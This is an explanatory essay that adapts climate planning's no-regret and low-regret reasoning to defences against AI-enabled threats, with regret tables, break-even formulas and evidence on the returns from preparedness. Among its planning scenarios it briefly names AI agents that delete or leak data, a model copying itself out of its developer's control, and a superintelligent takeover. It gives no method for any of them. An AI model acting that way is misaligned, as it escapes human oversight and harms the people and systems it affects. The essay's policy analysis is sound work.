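# No-regret and low-regret measures against AI-enabled threats

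## What no-regret and low-regret mean, and how the terms reached AI policy

A no-regret measure is a precaution that is worth its cost however the future turns out. The term comes from climate policy, where governments must spend money now to prepare for a climate that nobody can forecast with confidence. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) risks have borrowed it because they face a similar problem. They apply it to general defences such as backups, software patches, strong login, manual fallbacks for essential services, and routine testing for new diseases. For example, a hospital that can restore its records from a backup is better off after a fire, an ordinary ransomware attack, or an attack that only AI made possible. A low-regret measure may lose a little in some futures but gains much in others.

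### The planning problem in climate adaptation

Climate policy consists of mitigation, which cuts emissions, and adaptation, which adjusts buildings, farms and coasts to the change that happens anyway. Adaptation is hard largely because it deals with things that last a long time. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, a World Bank paper (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012), gives time scales of 30 to 200 years for dams and reservoirs, 30 to 150 years for buildings, and more than a century for land-use plans. Engineers used to base such designs on past weather records, but those records are a poor guide in a changing climate. Relying on a climate model instead can be worse than using no model.

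Suppose an engineer in Ghana wants to know how much rain a reservoir will catch at the end of this century. One climate model projects that the country's annual rainfall in 2080–2100 will be 20% above its 1980–2000 level, while another projects that it will be 30% below. Averaging the models would hide this kind of disagreement. Over India, about half the models show more rain and half show less, so the average shows no change. Finer regional modelling adds detail to the wet and dry forecasts but doesn't narrow the gap between them. Planners also can't treat the share of models that agree on an outcome as its probability, because all the models rest on the same incomplete science. For example, the sea-level estimates in the 2007 report of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, all misrepresented the role of moving ice, so their range did not reflect the real uncertainty.

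The economist Stéphane Hallegatte, who led the World Bank paper, had earlier illustrated the difficulty with the example of a building. In *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change* (Hallegatte, 2010), he pointed out that a building for the climate of Córdoba is no harder or more expensive to design than one for the climate of Paris. It is harder to design a building that copes with both, and two climate models projected very different climates for Paris in 2070.

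Hallegatte and colleagues call this condition deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that link the main forces shaping the future, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Any one of the three is enough. The yearly number of car accidents in France is also uncertain, but not deeply so, because ample records give reliable probabilities.

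Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works badly under deep uncertainty. In the same paper's example, a system to protect New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes costs about $20 billion to build. Its estimated benefits range from $0.6 billion to more than $140 billion, depending on assumptions about how often such storms strike, how much damage a flood does, how much the analyst discounts future benefits, and how much extra weight the analyst gives to losses among the poor. All of these assumptions are defensible, so the calculation can support either building the system or not building it.

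Hallegatte and colleagues therefore look for robust plans, meaning plans that do acceptably well across many futures. They illustrate this with a forested river basin. A plan built around one medium-sized dam scores best if climate and land use go on as before, but does real harm if rainfall grows heavier, through erosion, silt and flooding. A plan with one small dam, community earthworks and a large forestry programme scores lowest of the three candidates in the expected future, yet it does some good in all four futures in the example. That is the property behind the phrase "no-regret". It is a weaker property than the phrase suggests, because if the future does resemble the past, the government would have done better with the medium-sized dam. (Decision theorists call a gap of that kind "regret", and by their measure a no-regret plan can have plenty of it.)

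### Four kinds of option and five strategies

*Identifying adaptation options*, a guidance note for planners from the UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), defines no-regrets options as those that deliver net social and economic benefits whatever the extent of future climate change. One example is repairing leaking water pipes, which saves water in any climate. Those savings matter more if droughts get worse.

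Low-regrets options cost relatively little, and their benefits may be large but come mainly if the climate changes as projected. The standard example is extra drainage capacity in a new development. Water managers in Copenhagen size their drains for 70% more runoff than they have now, partly for population growth and partly for heavier rain. Nobody can calculate the right figure, but wider pipes add little to the bill at the design stage, so the city loses little if the heavier rain never comes. Digging up a finished system to enlarge it is expensive.

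Win-win options reduce climate risk and also serve another social, environmental or economic aim. A re-created flood plain, for example, stores floodwater and shelters wildlife. Flexible options, such as a phased withdrawal from an eroding coast, proceed in stages so that planners can change course as they learn. Delay also counts as a flexible option if planners keep monitoring the risk and building the capacity to act.

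These categories overlap. UKCIP lists avoiding new building on flood plains as no-regrets, but lists restricting development in flood-prone areas, which is nearly the same measure, as low-regrets. Hallegatte and colleagues also give limits on flood-plain building as a no-regret example, then note a paragraph later that refusing to urbanise an area has a cost, since it may block profitable investments. Whether a building ban is no-regret depends on whether the landowner's lost profit counts as a cost, and much of the disagreement over the label is about costs of that kind.

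Hallegatte had already set no-regret measures within a longer list. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008) has five strategies:

1. Choose no-regret measures, which yield benefits even without climate change. In many coastal cities a sea wall would pay for itself against today's storm surges, and a rising sea only adds to its value.
2. Prefer reversible and flexible choices. A city that refuses to build on doubtful land can change its mind almost overnight. A city that has built there must later choose between retreat and expensive protection.
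3. Buy safety margins where they are cheap, as Copenhagen does with its drains.
4. Prefer "soft" measures such as early warning, evacuation and insurance to "hard" ones such as sea walls and dikes.
5. Shorten the horizon of the decision. Foresters plant species with a shorter rotation, and builders can put up cheaper, shorter-lived houses where flooding may increase.

Only the first strategy requires a benefit in every future. The other four allow measures that would be wasted in some futures, but keep the waste small or the decision open. A planner who rejects every measure that fails the no-regret test may therefore reject some measures worth taking.

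The idea also raises the question of why anyone still has to recommend a measure that is worth taking in every future. Studying floods in Mumbai, Hallegatte found many no-regret options that nobody had taken up, and suggested that the causes might be poor access to capital, fragmented institutions, and the weak political position of the people most at risk. In *Early Value-for-Money Adaptation*, a report for the British aid ministry, Watkiss, Hunt and Savage (2014) add that some options classed as no-regret have costs that the appraisal left out, such as farmland lost to a conservation scheme or the labour of setting it up. A neglected measure may therefore not be no-regret at all.

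### Two senses of "no-regret"

The term started in climate mitigation policy, where it meant ways of cutting emissions that save money anyway, such as energy efficiency. Vanuatu's National Advisory Board on Climate Change still defines it that way, as measures whose benefits, such as lower energy bills and less local pollution, equal or exceed their cost to society without counting the benefit to the climate. The meaning split when adaptation planners adopted the term. *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide*, by Preston, Mustelin and Maloney, describes two senses in use and also raises wider objections to the idea. In the strict sense, a measure brings a net benefit under every future scenario, while in the loose sense it deals with a present hazard and may also have side benefits.

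A measure can qualify in one sense but not the other. New parks in Paris would cool the city and please its residents, so they easily qualify in the loose sense. But Hallegatte noted that they would also raise land prices, shrink homes and make it harder for poorer households to find housing. Listing the parks' side benefits cannot settle whether they bring a net benefit, which remains an open question. Others have stretched the term further. ClimateXChange's *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*, a Scottish briefing, adds the condition that a no-regret action involves no hard trade-offs with other policy aims. CS-NOW, a British research project, uses "no/low regret" for actions with little or no trade-off between adaptation and mitigation.

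"Low-regret" is defined less consistently. Watkiss and colleagues found several competing definitions. Some people use the term for a no-regret measure with hidden costs. Others use it for a measure that is probably worth taking today but whose benefits are hard to price, for a cheap measure with large benefits if the climate changes, or for any option that is robust or flexible.

From here on, "no-regret" is used in the strict sense, for a measure whose benefits at least equal its full costs in every future the planner considers, including one in which AI adds little to today's threats. Full costs include purchase, upkeep, staff time, inconvenience to users, harm to third parties, and whatever the same money would have achieved elsewhere. A low-regret measure may lose a little in some of those futures but gains much in others.

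### Adaptation to AI

AI policy now has its own version of the split between mitigation and adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws the parallel explicitly. It observes that most efforts to manage the risks of more advanced AI try to change the systems or control who can use them. Developers filter inputs and outputs, release models in stages, or train them to refuse dangerous requests. The paper calls these steps capability-modifying interventions, and they correspond to cutting emissions. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given and changes other things in society to reduce harm.

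Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside restrictions on AI systems because they expect restrictions to become less effective over time. Training keeps getting cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from any model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) they hold. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request. Restrictions also hinder honest users, since a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

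Adaptation can act at three points, which the paper illustrates with spear phishing, the use of fraudulent messages written for a specific victim. A company practises avoidance when it makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find, so that criminals have less information to use. Staff training, warnings on suspicious emails and tight limits on who can open sensitive files are forms of defence, which stop the attack after the email arrives. Remedy takes effect after a break-in. For instance, the company might have planted false documents on its servers so that a buyer of the stolen files cannot trust them.

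For attacks on power grids and hospitals, the suggested remedies are backup power, spare capacity, and drills for restarting the grid. The no-regret argument for these measures is that they would be useful even without an AI-enabled attack, because storms cut off hospitals too. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about the merits of the particular measures they list, so their framework doesn't establish which ones to fund first. By 2026, the label "low-regret" was being used in policy lists to identify those priorities.

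*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites cars as a precedent for adaptation on this scale. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, partly because of seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. But deaths had risen along with traffic for decades before then, which makes the example less encouraging.

### The threats, and why nobody can agree on the odds

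AI-enabled threats are harms that AI makes easier, faster or larger. The broadest survey of them is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. It has three categories, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Some of it needs little skill. High-school students, for example, have used openly available AI systems to make deepfakes that humiliate women and girls. Malfunctions range from unreliability to loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them. Systemic risks, such as the loss of jobs or of human autonomy, arise from wide use of AI even when each system works as intended. General defences such as backups and patches mostly address the first two categories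 and do nothing about job losses.

AI-enabled threats show all three marks of deep uncertainty. First, analysts have no agreed model of how AI capabilities lead to harm. Skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers, who exploit them, and defenders, who repair them, and nobody can yet say with confidence which side gains more. Second, analysts have no agreed probabilities. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) reported that Bengio and colleagues called the overall trajectory of AI "deeply uncertain". According to *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, they also allowed that progress up to 2030 might slow, plateau or continue. Third, analysts disagree over values, most visibly over whether the benefits of openly released models justify the risks.

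Even a careful count of past incidents gives unreliable estimates of risk, because AI's part in a given harm is often indirect and diffuse. Bernardi and colleagues argue that it is far more so than the part played by smoking or greenhouse gases. Climate planners also never had to deal with an opponent. Attackers search a network for its weakest machine, and the value of a defence depends partly on what they do once it is in place.

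People can still agree on particular measures. One official might put the chance of an AI-enabled attack on a hospital's power supply at 2% and another at 50%, but both can vote for a backup generator if its protection against storms and equipment faults is alone worth the full cost.

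## How to test whether a measure is no-regret

To test a measure, a planner lists possible futures, estimates the measure's benefits and costs in each, and checks whether it leaves people worse off in any of them. The arithmetic is easy, and most disputes are about which futures, costs and alternatives to include and whose gains and losses to count.

### Four futures and a list of costs

Four futures are enough to separate most measures against AI-enabled threats:

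- Future A: AI adds little to today's threats. Ransomware gangs, storms, software faults and natural epidemics carry on much as before.
- Future B: Misuse of AI spreads widely. Criminals and terrorists use it for fraud, break-ins and work on dangerous pathogens.
- Future C: AI accidents and misbehaving agents are frequent. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and in this future they often delete data, leak it or halt services although nobody meant any harm.
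- Future D: A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human being or organisation, attempts a takeover.

A measure that would be worth its cost in future A, as a hospital's backup generator may be, can be justified without a forecast about AI. Nobody has to think future A is likely for the test to work.

The futures overlap. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) lists several scenarios for which AI companies' safety policies have no explicit triggers or response plans. In one, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so the scenario falls between C and D. In another, a disruption of computer networks, which could start with misuse or an accident, spreads to the biosafety controls of research laboratories. If a measure's value depends on a mixed case like these, the planner should add that case as a fifth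 future.

For each measure m and each future s, the planner then estimates a net benefit, V(m, s). This is the harm that the measure prevents, plus any other gains, minus all the losses it causes. For a hospital's backups, the losses include the cost of storage, the hours that staff spend practising a restore, any delay to doctors during that practice, the harm to patients if thieves steal the extra copy of their records, and whatever else the money would have achieved, perhaps by paying for another nurse.

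That last item is easy to get wrong. If the planner subtracts the value of the best rival security measure from that of backups in each future, backups pass only if they are the best choice in every future, and almost no measure is. Here, V covers the money's ordinary use, such as paying for the nurse, and excludes the rival measures under consideration, which enter the calculation separately. "Doing nothing" means leaving the money in its ordinary use, and it scores zero in every future by definition.

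### Two formulas

The planners' test is the strict sense of "no-regret" written as a formula. A measure m passes if

V(m, s) ≥ 0 for every future s.

This matches the definition from UKCIP, whose guidance adds that no-regrets measures do need investment but are at least cost-neutral overall.

Regret in the decision theorist's sense is a different quantity. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule based on it in 1951. The regret of measure m in future s is the gap between the best result that any available option m′ would have given in that future and the result that m gives:

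R(m, s) = (max over m′ of V(m′, s)) − V(m, s).

Regret is never negative, and it is zero where m was the best choice. Under Savage's minimax regret rule, the planner finds each option's largest regret across all the futures and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The rule needs no probabilities. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) describes how planners in Britain have used it, under the name "least worst regret", to decide how much electricity generating capacity to procure several years ahead.

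The planners' test compares a measure with doing nothing, while regret is measured against the best alternative, so a measure can pass the test and still carry regret. Doing nothing passes the test because it scores exactly zero in every future, but it often carries more regret than any other option on the list.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government can afford one of three measures, or it can do nothing. Each cell gives the net benefit in points, with the regret in brackets.

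| Option | A | B | C | D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (3) | 0 (9) | 0 (5) | 0 (0) | 9 |
| Tested backups | 3 (0) | 7 (2) | 5 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 |
| Pathogen early warning | 1 (2) | 8 (1) | 1 (4) | 0 (0) | 4 |
| Scanning all private messages | −4 (7) | 9 (0) | −2 (7) | −1 (1) | 7 |

In future B, scanning messages gives the best result, 9 points. Backups give 7, so the regret of backups is 2. In future A, backups give the best result, 3 points, and scanning gives −4, so the regret of scanning is 7.

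Backups and early warning both pass the planners' test. Scanning fails it in three futures out of four, since it costs money, reduces privacy, and leads to false accusations even when there is little extra crime to catch. The government should buy backups under minimax regret, because their largest regret is only 2. It would still have some regret if misuse became widespread, because both other measures would have done better.

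Suppose that in future D the takeover comes before the backups have recovered their cost, so their net benefit there is −1 instead of 0. They then fail the planners' test. Early warning still passes, so a government that insisted on a no-regret measure would have to buy early warning instead of backups. It would give up 2 points in future A and 4 in future C, and gain only 1 point in B and 1 in D. Hardly anyone would make that trade. But the largest regret of backups is still 2, the smallest on the list, so "low-regret" describes them well. For most practical purposes low-regret is the more useful category, because almost any measure that costs something will lose a little in some conceivable future.

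### Why regret, and not the worst outcome

Minimax, the simpler rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is useless here because of future D. Suppose the government counts total outcomes instead of net benefits, and a takeover subtracts 1,000 points whatever anyone did beforehand. Every option's worst outcome is then in D, so the other three futures have no influence on the choice. Doing nothing scores −1,000 and backups score −1,001, so under minimax the government should do nothing. If it calculates regret instead, the 1,000 points cancel out because they are in every option's result for D. Zachary makes the general point that a single scenario with high losses under every option can determine the minimax choice, even if the scenario is unlikely and the decision hardly affects it.

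Savage had a related worry that someone following minimax might choose to ignore even extensive information, according to *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015). In 1992 Parmigiani suggested that minimax regret has the same flaw, so its advantage over minimax on this point is open to dispute.

Outcomes can also be bad even when regret is low. Hallegatte and colleagues report a study of a planned reservoir in northern Greece. Its ideal size varied across 19 climate models, from 23% smaller to 1% larger than it would be without climate change. The analysts calculated the loss from building for one model when another proved right, and found a size for which that loss was never more than 0.4%. But even with the best possible dam, climate change could cut the value of the whole water supply by up to 30%. Similarly, the zeros for regret in column D mean only that no other option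 on the list would have helped more.

### What regret leaves out

Minimax regret ignores how likely each future is. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) calls the evidence for using it weak, and objects that sparing decision makers discomfort is not a sound basis for a decision. In the example, anyone who gave future B a probability above about 78%, and future A the rest, would expect more from scanning than from backups. The usual defence of the rule is that planners use it when they cannot agree on probabilities. That seems fair for AI, although few people would give all four futures exactly equal attention if pressed.

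A less obvious weakness of minimax regret is that a few extreme futures can determine the result. Zachary proves this for decisions about how much of something to buy, assuming that the cost functions are convex, which roughly means that mistakes get more expensive the further the amount is from the ideal. Two scenarios then always determine the answer, and the rest don't matter unless one of them becomes more extreme. Similarly, the government could delete futures A and D from the example's table without changing any figure in the last column. So a planner who used minimax regret alone would give no special weight to future A, the future on which the idea of a no-regret measure rests. The planners' test makes up for that, which is a good reason to use both.

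The ranking of options can also depend on the criterion. In *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*, Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues (2025) observe that some energy studies call options "no-regret" or "low-regret" without calculating the regret. They calculated it across 1,000 futures for different uses of Switzerland's wood residues, manure and other biomass in a net-zero energy system in 2050. Turning the biomass into both fuels and chemicals had the lowest average regret, 39 million Swiss francs a year, and the lowest maximum, 562 million. Even so, it was the best choice in only 26% of the futures. Making mainly hydrogen had the second-lowest maximum regret but an average more than four times that of the leading strategy. Making mainly chemicals was the best choice as often as the leading strategy, but had the highest maximum regret of the five main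 candidates.

Some conclusions held under every criterion. Switzerland now uses most of its biomass for low-temperature heat and for plants that produce both heat and power. In each of the 1,000 futures, continuing this use cost at least 1,454 million francs a year more than the best strategy. Wiest and colleagues call the current use a "must-avoid". Doing nothing is similar in the worked example, since backups do at least as well in all four futures and better in three. Planners can often rule out a bad option with confidence even when they can't agree on the best one.

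### What flips a verdict

Whether a measure counts as no-regret depends on four choices the planner makes before calculating anything, and an advocate can get the desired answer by adjusting any of them.

The list of futures is the easiest part of the test to adjust. If backups lose a point in future D, deleting D makes them no-regret again. If a ministry considered only future B, scanning everyone's messages would pass the planners' test and carry no regret. Planners also leave out futures by accident. Ho Chi Minh City spent some fifteen years planning and starting to build flood defences, including 6,000 km of canals and pipes and about 172 km of dikes and river barriers. Hallegatte and colleagues report that the increases in rainfall and tide levels over a decade had already exceeded the projections behind the plans, and that some variables had passed the maximum the designers considered.

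The test can also go wrong by leaving out costs. Early warning passes in future A by a single point. If health workers also spend 2 points' worth of time chasing false alarms, its score in A falls to −1 and it fails. Some climate planners addressed this problem in their definitions. *Adaptation in the UK* (Ranger, Millner and colleagues, 2010), a brief written to support the country's official advisers on adaptation, defines no-regrets options as those that provide benefits under any climate scenario and don't limit flexibility later. The brief describes this in a footnote as a narrow definition that does not imply zero costs or zero trade-offs with other investments. Options that are no-regret with respect to climate may still be expensive or a poor use of the money.

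The brief's definition is weaker than UKCIP's, which requires a net benefit. A costly sea wall that prevents a little flooding in every climate meets the brief's definition, but it meets UKCIP's only if preventing that flooding is worth more than the wall costs. Similarly, someone who calls an AI policy measure no-regret because it would be useful in all four futures still has to show that its benefits cover its cost.

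Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which measure minimax regret recommends. Suppose an official adds a fifth option to the example, a permanent quarantine for all arriving travellers, worth 12 points in future B and −6 in each of the others. Its largest regret is 11, so nobody following minimax regret would choose it. But it raises the best available result in B from 9 to 12, which raises the largest regret of backups from 2 to 5. The largest regret of early warning stays at 4. Under this rule, the government should now buy early warning instead of backups, though neither measure has changed. Zachary calls this property of the rule dubious, and it gives officials a reason to add options they don't intend to choose. The planners' test avoids this problem because it compares each measure only with doing nothing. Officials can also leave out a good alternative, which makes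 a mediocre measure look like the best on offer.

Finally, the benefits and costs may belong to different people. Suppose the 3 points that backups earn in future A consist of a gain of 5 for patients and a cost of 2 for the hospital. Society gains overall, but a hospital manager who looks only at the hospital's budget sees a loss. Mengesha argues that this is generally true of spending on robustness in AI. The benefits spread over many people, while the costs fall on whoever must slow development, narrow a product's use or pay for standby capacity, so organisations spend too little on it. This is another reason why a measure worth taking in every future may still need a subsidy or a legal requirement. The same mismatch can also make a measure look better than it is. A ministry that counts the crimes its scanning prevents, but not the harm to the people whose messages it reads, will overrate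 scanning in every future.

### Running the test on many futures

Robust decision making is the computational version of this exercise. Lempert (2025) explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts first agree with stakeholders on the goals, options and main uncertainties. They then simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, use an algorithm to find what the futures where it fails have in common, revise the plan to address those weaknesses, and test it again. Hallegatte and colleagues put the cost at around $100,000 where a suitable simulation already exists and up to $500,000 where analysts have to build one. Mengesha recommends the method for AI policy, where it could at least expose plans that depend on one forecast. It will be harder to use there than for planning a reservoir,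 because analysts have no agreed model of how AI capabilities lead to harm, and running a bad model a thousand times could easily give them false confidence.

### Four questions for each measure

Most decisions don't need a simulation. Ranger and colleagues conclude that detailed quantitative ranking is typically necessary only where the choice is sensitive to the assumptions and involves significant trade-offs. For backups, patches and the other common defences, four questions do most of the work:

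1. Does it pay in future A? If it doesn't, the measure may still be a good bet, but its supporters have to say how likely and how harmful they expect the AI-enabled threat to be.
2. Does it do harm in any future? A measure can pay in A and still backfire elsewhere. In Ho Chi Minh City, people moved into areas where planners had not expected them to settle, perhaps because the flood defences gave an illusion of safety. A security measure could encourage carelessness in the same way, or give an attacker something new to exploit.
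3. Who bears the cost? The answer may be a budget holder, the staff, the users or people who never agreed to the measure. It shows whether anyone has left a group out of the sum, and whether those who must act have any reason to do so.
4. Can planners undo it? The regret from a reversible measure stops growing once they learn that they chose badly. Ranger and colleagues expect the really difficult choices under climate uncertainty to be few, and mostly confined to urgent, long-lived and inflexible projects whose costs nobody can recover. Economists can put a price on flexibility by adding the value of the options that a project creates to its expected net benefit, and subtracting the value of those it destroys. By that reckoning, a government may do well to buy a plot of land it has no use for yet, because it can build there later and could not if a developer got there first. Flexibility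 usually costs something at the start. For example, a flood wall needs larger foundations if engineers are to raise it later, and the extra concrete is part of the full cost even if they never do.

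## Justifying AI defences by their value against existing threats

A hospital's backups can be worth their cost just for recovering from staff mistakes and ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. Vaccine factories can be worth theirs just for responding to natural epidemics. When existing threats justify the cost, the buyer doesn't need a forecast about AI.

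Existing threats fully justify a measure only if its benefits against them cover its whole cost. Many good measures fall somewhat short, and for those it helps to work out how likely the AI threat would have to be to justify the remaining cost.

### The break-even probability

Let C be the full cost of a measure and B0 its benefit against threats that already exist. Let B1 be the extra benefit if a particular AI-enabled threat arrives, and p the probability that it does. On average, the measure is worth adopting if

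B0 + pB1 ≥ C.

If B1 is positive, the break-even probability is therefore

p* = (C − B0) / B1.

Suppose a measure costs 10 points, prevents 8 points of damage from existing threats, and would prevent another 100 if the AI threat arrived. The break-even probability of the AI threat, p*, is then 2/100, or 2%. An official who put the probability at 50% would strongly favour the measure, and one who put it at 2% would be indifferent. If the measure had no present benefit, p* would be 10%. If its present benefit were 12 points, it would produce a net gain of 2 points even if the AI threat never arrived, so the decision would not depend on p.

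In future A, where AI adds little to today's threats, a measure's net benefit is B0 − C. If B0 is at least C, the measure passes the planners' test in that future. It also passes in the other futures unless it backfires in one of them, which would make B1 negative.

B1 is about as hard to estimate as p. If the measure would save only 20 points in an AI-enabled attack, perhaps because a capable attacker would find a way around it, p* rises from 2% to 10%. If a measure is already worthwhile against existing threats, the planner doesn't need to estimate B1 or p to justify it.

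Both estimates are needed again when money is short. Suppose two measures cost 10 points each. One has a B0 of 12 and a B1 of 10, and the other has a B0 of 11 and a B1 of 100. Both are worth their cost against existing threats alone, but the second is better value if p is above about 1.1%. A government that can afford only one still needs a view on the AI threat, although a rough one is enough.

### Measured returns on preparedness

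The case for a measure thus depends heavily on B0. Economists have estimated the returns on general preparedness mainly for natural disasters and pandemics, and most results are favourable.

The National Institute of Building Sciences, in *Mitigation Saves* (2020), estimates that $27 billion of US public spending since 1995 on protection against floods, wind, earthquakes and fires will eventually save $160 billion, or about $6 per dollar spent. Up-to-date building codes save $11 per dollar and add only about 1% to construction costs compared with 1990 standards. Strengthening existing roads and power, water and telephone networks saves $4 per dollar.

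These savings are estimates from models. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *State-by-State Benefits of Federal Natural Disaster Mitigation Grants* (2019), the institute estimates how much the spending will reduce repair bills, casualties, business interruptions and insurance costs. The results also depend on the monetary value that analysts assign to human life. Avoided deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress make up 89% of the benefit of the grants against wind damage.

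The grants aren't a fair sample of all possible projects either. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, federal law and policy allow the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay only for mitigation projects that are cost-effective. A high average return on projects that passed this test doesn't show what projects that would fail it would return. Retrofit Magazine reports that people used an earlier ratio of 4 to 1, which covered only FEMA-funded measures, to justify mitigation of every kind. Quoting the newer ratios in support of data backups would repeat that mistake. The institute lists business continuity plans and warning systems, the measures most similar to the defences proposed against AI, among those whose returns nobody has established.

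A more basic error is to treat the disaster as certain. Suppose a flood barrier costs $1 million, lasts 20 years, and would prevent $10 million of damage in a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year. An analyst who assumes the flood will happen would report a return of 10 to 1. The expected saving is 1% of $10 million for each of 20 years, or $2 million, so the return is 2 to 1 before discounting. Mechler (2016), in *Reviewing estimates of the economic efficiency of disaster risk management*, blames this error for much of the exaggeration in the literature, where some studies report returns of more than 1,000 to 1. Mechler focused on studies that accounted for probability and found that benefits averaged about four times costs, though this average comes from only about 40 studies, most of them about floods.

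The error is still common. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Beyond the Payoff* (2025) estimates that each dollar not invested in resilience costs an average of $22.60 in lost economic activity, but a disaster strikes in 2035 in every scenario it models. If the chance of that disaster were 10%, the expected loss would be $2.26. Success stories can be misleading in a similar way. The brewer Anheuser-Busch spent $11 million strengthening a California brewery just before the 1994 Northridge earthquake and saved $2 billion, according to the National Institute of Building Sciences. Presumably many other firms have strengthened buildings that have not yet been through an earthquake.

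Evidence from observed losses is rarer. In *Estimating the loss-reduction effects of disaster preparedness and mitigation*, Miao and Davlasheridze (2024) tracked flood and storm damage in more than 1,800 US counties from 2000 to 2019. They compared each county with itself over time, so permanent differences between counties don't distort the result. Federal aid generally reduced later property damage, and the Emergency Management Performance Grant, which supports local emergency planning and staff, had the largest effect on floods. This is more encouraging for continuity plans than the building-code figures, although counties that win grants may also be improving in other ways.

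In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimated the value of building vaccine capacity before it is needed. They used records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate what share are severe, and records from the most recent 20 years to estimate how often epidemics of any size occur. From these, they put the chance of a pandemic at least as bad as Covid-19 at about 1% a year. They then estimated the monetary value of deaths, lost output and lost schooling at each level of severity. This gave an expected loss of more than $700 billion a year, with a range of $350 billion to $2.1 trillion under other plausible assumptions.

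A programme costing $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards would provide enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months. Its expected net gain, compared with waiting for the next pandemic to begin, is more than $500 billion, a figure that doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. If this estimate is roughly right, the programme's benefits against existing threats far exceed its cost, which justifies it without an estimate of the chance of an AI-designed pathogen.

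The estimate's weak point is its dependence on a small number of very severe pandemics, which account for most of the expected loss. Glennerster and colleagues capped severity at a high estimate for the 1918 flu, 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, and tested other caps. Their cap is cautious for natural diseases, but the death rate from an engineered disease might exceed it.

### Why measures that pay are not already in place

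Many governments and firms put off preparation, even though it seems to be worth much more than it costs. There are at least five possible reasons for this, and government action can address some of them better than others.

Precautions often have spillovers, meaning that whoever pays for them gets only part of the benefit. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that having capacity for 1.5 billion courses of Covid-19 vaccine a year three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion to society, far more than the manufacturers earned from the vaccines. ENR's *Federal Grant Hazard Mitigation Benefit-Cost Ratio Is 6:1* reports that the largest gains from exceeding building codes go to tenants, while developers decide what to build. Governments can correct this with subsidies, purchase commitments or legal minimum standards.

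Countries can also free-ride on one another. A country that builds its own vaccine capacity competes less for doses in a pandemic, which leaves more for everyone else. But free-riding can't be the only reason countries invest too little, because Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion by acting alone, and Brazil $15 billion.

Weakest-link effects are different, because a precaution may be useless unless others take it too. Suppose a hospital shares a network with the laboratory that tests its blood samples, and an intruder who gets into either can reach both. Securing its own side costs each organisation 2 points, and each avoids 5 points of losses only if both sides are secure. If both secure their sides, each gains 3 points. If only the hospital does, it loses 2. So each has good reason to secure its side only if it expects the other to do the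 same. The problem grows with the number of members. If 20 organisations each have an independent 95% chance of doing their part, the chance that all of them do is only about 36%. A binding minimum standard solves most of this problem, provided that the poorest members can afford to comply.

Short budgets are harder to fix, because they affect governments as much as anyone. Voters rarely notice a disaster that didn't happen, and the World Bank's *Disaster Mitigation is Cost Effective* (2013) observes that politicians seldom gain from reducing disaster risk unless the work is visible. *Taking the uncertainty in climate-change vulnerability assessment seriously* (Patt, Klein and de la Vega-Leinert, 2005) cites research showing that most people buy too little insurance until just after a disaster, and then buy too much. Preparedness programmes are also easy to cancel. Twenty US states sued in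 July 2025 after FEMA ended its Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme. According to the GAO, a court ordered FEMA to reverse the decision that December, and FEMA invited new applications in March 2026. Multi-year funding set by law would help, but a later government can usually undo it.

Transaction costs are the effort of arranging a measure, separate from its price. Applicants for FEMA grants must show that their projects are cost-effective, and the GAO found that they struggled with the data and resources this requires. A small town may give up on a good project for that reason. Governments can reduce this effort with standard forms, ready-made calculations and shared technical staff. Any effort that remains is part of the measure's cost and belongs in C.

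Finally, the measure's benefits may be smaller than its supporters believe, or its costs larger, as Watkiss and colleagues found for some climate measures. In that case, the people who declined it were right, and a law requiring it would make matters worse. Governments can fund better evidence, but they shouldn't assume that every neglected measure is a market failure. They can check by looking at organisations that would bear all the costs and keep nearly all the benefits. If well-run firms in that position still decline the measure, hidden costs are a more likely explanation than spillovers.

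### Resilience as a policy for many views of AI

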